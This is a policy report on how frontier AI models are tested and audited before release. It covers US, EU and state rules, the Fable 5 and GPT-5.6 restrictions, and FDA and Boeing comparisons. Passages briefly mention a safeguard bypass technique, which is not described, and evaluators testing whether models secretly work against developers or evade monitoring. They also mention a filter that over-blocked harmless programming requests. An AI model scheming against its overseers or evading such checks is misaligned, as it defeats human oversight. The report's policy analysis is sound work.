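| Company staff | Everything | Know the model best | The developer | The developer decides | Only if managers grant it |
| Paid auditor | What the contract provides | Strong on procedures, variable on models | The developer | Set by the contract | None, but can refuse to sign off |
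| Evaluator placed inside the company | Close to that of staff, on agreed subjects | Specialists in one kind of risk | Varies | Agreed with the developer | None |
| Government institute | The model, often without safeguards | Can draw on secret intelligence | Taxpayers | The government decides | None of its own in the US or Britain |

Company staff work for people who want to launch the model. An auditor is more independent, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a more lenient one next year. Auditors are best at checking whether a company kept its promises, such as running every test in its own safety framework. A yearly audit also comes too late for most releases, because the leading developers release several models a year.

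Evaluators placed inside a company can examine a model during training and read the company's incident records, which a tester with four days before a launch cannot do. But they may become reluctant to criticise developers they have worked alongside for months, and the company can end the arrangement.

A government institute has nothing to sell, but it depends on politicians for its budget. The American institute, CAISI, became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, puts the budget at $15 million and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million.

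### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part. The agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can suggest corrections but not require them.

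President Trump added a second, separate process on 2 June with *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

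The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offers five still complies. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The relevant section of the order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will miss dangers if major developers do not take part, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly or if the time allowed is too short.

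The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the August deadline and limited it to hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials went through it with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

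Outsiders know about the framework only from unnamed people who attended the briefings. These attendees told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither of those terms. They said it also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

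During the 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. But officials asked for models close to launch, so these restrictions would only reduce the risks from internal use for a short time before release.

Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but not for the definition of a covered model, the time limit or the criteria for trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

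The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

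CAISI has become less open. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had no permanent director and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact with the White House might bring CAISI more money and influence, but it also makes inconvenient results easier for politicians to suppress.

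### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The first time the government stopped a model, it used export law, which is unrelated to either testing process. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

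Amazon had warned the government that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, CIO Dive reports. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. A group of cybersecurity experts argued that less powerful models had the same problem. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the issue, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the administration never explained its decision.

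Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested it. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

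Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. Trump's order, issued less than a month earlier, explicitly did not authorise mandatory approval. Lutnick's statement does not legally conflict with the order, because the department relied on export law. But developers learned that the government could stop a model regardless of the voluntary framework.

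Before Fable's launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the officials who received the warning had not been involved in those tests. The officials who could stop the model therefore acted on a single report, and the people who had tested it most had no formal role in the decision.

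The second case began before a release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration would approve customers case by case.

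OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House then cleared the launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July.

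The restriction lasted about two weeks. It was based on a request that OpenAI could in principle have refused, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model overnight. Without a published report, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found anything that OpenAI then fixed, so they can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

### Pledges since September

In late September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising stronger internal oversight. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By the end of December, the companies will hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. They will have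 minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are common standards to check. None of the commitments that Sputnik quotes would let the auditor delay a model's release.

OpenAI's plan for placed evaluators, announced in November, is more specific. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and linked the plan to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and can talk to the engineers. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and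 error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

This is much better access than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators could find a problem months before a launch, while it is still easy to fix. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators, and the plan as ITPro describes it gives them no power to delay a release. OpenAI was also under pressure, since California sued it the same week it announced the plan, over alleged losses of control.

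Anthropic wants the law to go further. In its statement on Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory tests before release. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules and pointed to models their companies had voluntarily held back. A company that holds back a model alone may lose customers to one that does not, so cautious companies have a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone.

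Congress is unlikely to pass a strong law soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats won only 56 Senate seats and about 250 House seats in November. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, to have a better chance.

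### Laws and bills elsewhere

Europe, Britain and several American states have chosen different kinds of testing and auditing.

| Rule | Mandatory? | Before release or periodic? | Who tests or audits? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Throughout the model's life | The developer; the European Commission may run its own evaluations | Nobody in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
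| EU code of practice | No, but following it helps show compliance with the Act | Before release, with later updates | The developer and, with some exceptions, outside evaluators | The developer, under its own criteria |
| UK practice | No | Before and after release | AISI | Only the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Every year | An independent auditor, who checks compliance | Nobody |
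| California SB 813 (bill) | No; companies seek certification for some protection in lawsuits | While the certificate lasts | Private bodies approved by the state | Nobody; the body can withdraw the certificate |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | Auditors must register, but nobody has to hire one | Neither | Auditors on a public register | Nobody |

None of these measures requires an official to approve a model before its release. SB 315 comes closest to compulsory outside scrutiny in the United States, but its auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules, which may be weak. AB 1405 deals with the more basic problem that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. SB 813 rewards companies for getting certified, so it would appeal most to those that expect to pass.

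### A deadline or a veto

Two proposals for a federal law differ on what should happen after a mandatory test. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and money. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants yearly independent audits that build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been evaluated.

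Sexton wants a mandatory review, and a developer could not release a model that failed it. A decision to block would have a time limit and be reversible where possible, and trusted defenders would get the model first. Either CAISI or private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the government and paid by the developers, could do the review.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July, gives such private organisations a more limited role. An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide whether a model may be released.

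Current tests can't answer Sexton's question, "Is this model safe to release?" A law could set a narrower test, such as whether testers can bypass the safeguards on a named dangerous capability with a stated amount of effort. If they can, the law could block the release until the developer fixes that weakness.

Whether to wait for a test depends on what the test is likely to prevent:

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the test finds a serious flaw the developer can correct, H is the harm avoided by correcting it before release rather than afterwards, and C is the loss from the delay. C includes the developer's lost income and whatever users could have done with the model in that time, such as fixing their own software.

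In a hypothetical example, a test takes 40 days and has a 5% chance of finding a correctable flaw in an open-weight model. If the model is released with the flaw, it causes $20 million of harm a day for 200 days, or $4 billion. The expected benefit of the test is 5% of that, or $200 million. If each day of delay costs $3 million, the test is worth waiting for, because the delay costs only $120 million.

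Now suppose the law sets a deadline of 30 days, after which the developer may release the model. The developer waits 30 days and publishes the weights. Ten days later the testers find the flaw, but the correction can't reach the copies people have already downloaded. This rule is worse than having no rule, because the wait cost $90 million and prevented nothing.

The calculation is different for a hosted model because the developer can correct it on day 40. If it launches on day 30, a flaw can do harm for only ten days, and the expected harm is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million. Waiting those ten days would cost $30 million. In this example it would even be better to launch at once and test while people use the model, unless the flaw could cause a catastrophe within days. A deadline is therefore easier to defend for hosted models with limited dangers than for open-weight models or models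 that could help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI has a good reason to want a deadline. An agency with $10 million a year could build up a backlog, and without a deadline the backlog would amount to a ban that nobody had voted for. But OpenAI's proposal makes the public bear the risk when Congress underfunds the tester. A developer could also use up the time by answering the tester's questions slowly.

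To keep a deadline meaningful, the clock could start only when the testers have everything they asked for, and they could get one extension if they explain in writing what remains to be done. During the extension, the developer could offer the model to vetted customers on its own servers but not publish the weights. These rules would have covered the 40-day test. They would not help if the testers reported a serious flaw on day 20 and the developer released the model anyway, which OpenAI's plan allows. Publicity might deter some companies, but a law should not rely on every developer caring about its reputation.

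### Drugs and aircraft

American drug law once had a rule much like OpenAI's. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had few cases, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors.

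Kelsey's delay worked because she could restart the review period. In 1962 Congress changed the law to keep a drug off the market until the FDA approved it, however long that took. Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective.

Critics of drug approval point out that patients suffer while they wait for good medicines. Sexton accepts that the FDA can take years to act and cites a sunscreen ingredient approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. But review times also depend on funding. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Even when the FDA misses a target date, the drug can't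 be sold until the agency approves it.

The target dates may have made drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before the target date later had more safety problems, including withdrawals, than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. The result is a reason to worry about hurried AI tests, even when a model is not automatically released if the testers miss their deadline.

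Drug approval is a poor guide to how long AI tests should take. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so a 14-month review can remain useful for a long time. AI developers replace their models within months. The FDA also mainly reviews evidence from trials in people, and no comparable evidence exists for most AI risks.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of whether a company's own staff can stand in for a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing equipped the plane with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

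A US House committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Company testers may therefore know about a danger without the regulator hearing of it, which is also the main risk with paid auditors and private verification organisations.

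The FAA's legal power to ground the aircraft did not help much either until the agency used it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

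The same system of delegation has certified many safe aircraft, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to do everything itself. Congress kept delegation after the crashes but gave the FAA more control over the people who do the work. The equivalent in AI would be a regulator that chooses or approves the auditor, pays it from a fee on all developers, and receives its findings at the same time as the company does. Auditors would then have less to lose by reporting a serious flaw.

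### Who might misuse the power to block

A president could use a veto to punish a company he dislikes. Sexton asks whether the administration treated Anthropic harshly because of the company's earlier quarrel with the Department of War, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale despite having similar capabilities to Fable 5. The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month, which weakens this suspicion but does not remove it. A president could also clear a dangerous model from a friendly company.

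Both cases show that these dangers already exist without a testing law. A good law could reduce them by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. It could also make a hold expire after a month or two unless the agency presents new evidence. But a president could still use export law unless Congress limited that power too.

Testing can favour large companies even if officials are fair. During a 30-day wait, OpenAI can still sell its older models, but a start-up with only one model has nothing to sell. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the August framework. Nolan reports that smaller companies fear customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the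 secret process a "de facto licensing regime". A high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, and free public testing would help those above it, but neither would help a company that is not allowed to read the rules.

Foreign open models are the hardest case because the August framework depends on cooperation with developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If a Chinese developer doesn't cooperate, American testers get the weights on the same day as everyone else. The testers can still warn defenders about what the model can do, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. The government could also bar cloud companies from hosting a model until testers have examined it. That would affect most ordinary users of a model as large as Kimi K3, but not attackers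 who run it abroad.

Free foreign models also reduce the risk that an American release adds. Delaying the release therefore prevents less harm, while users still go without the model. This makes the power to block most useful for models that are clearly more dangerous than anything already available for download.
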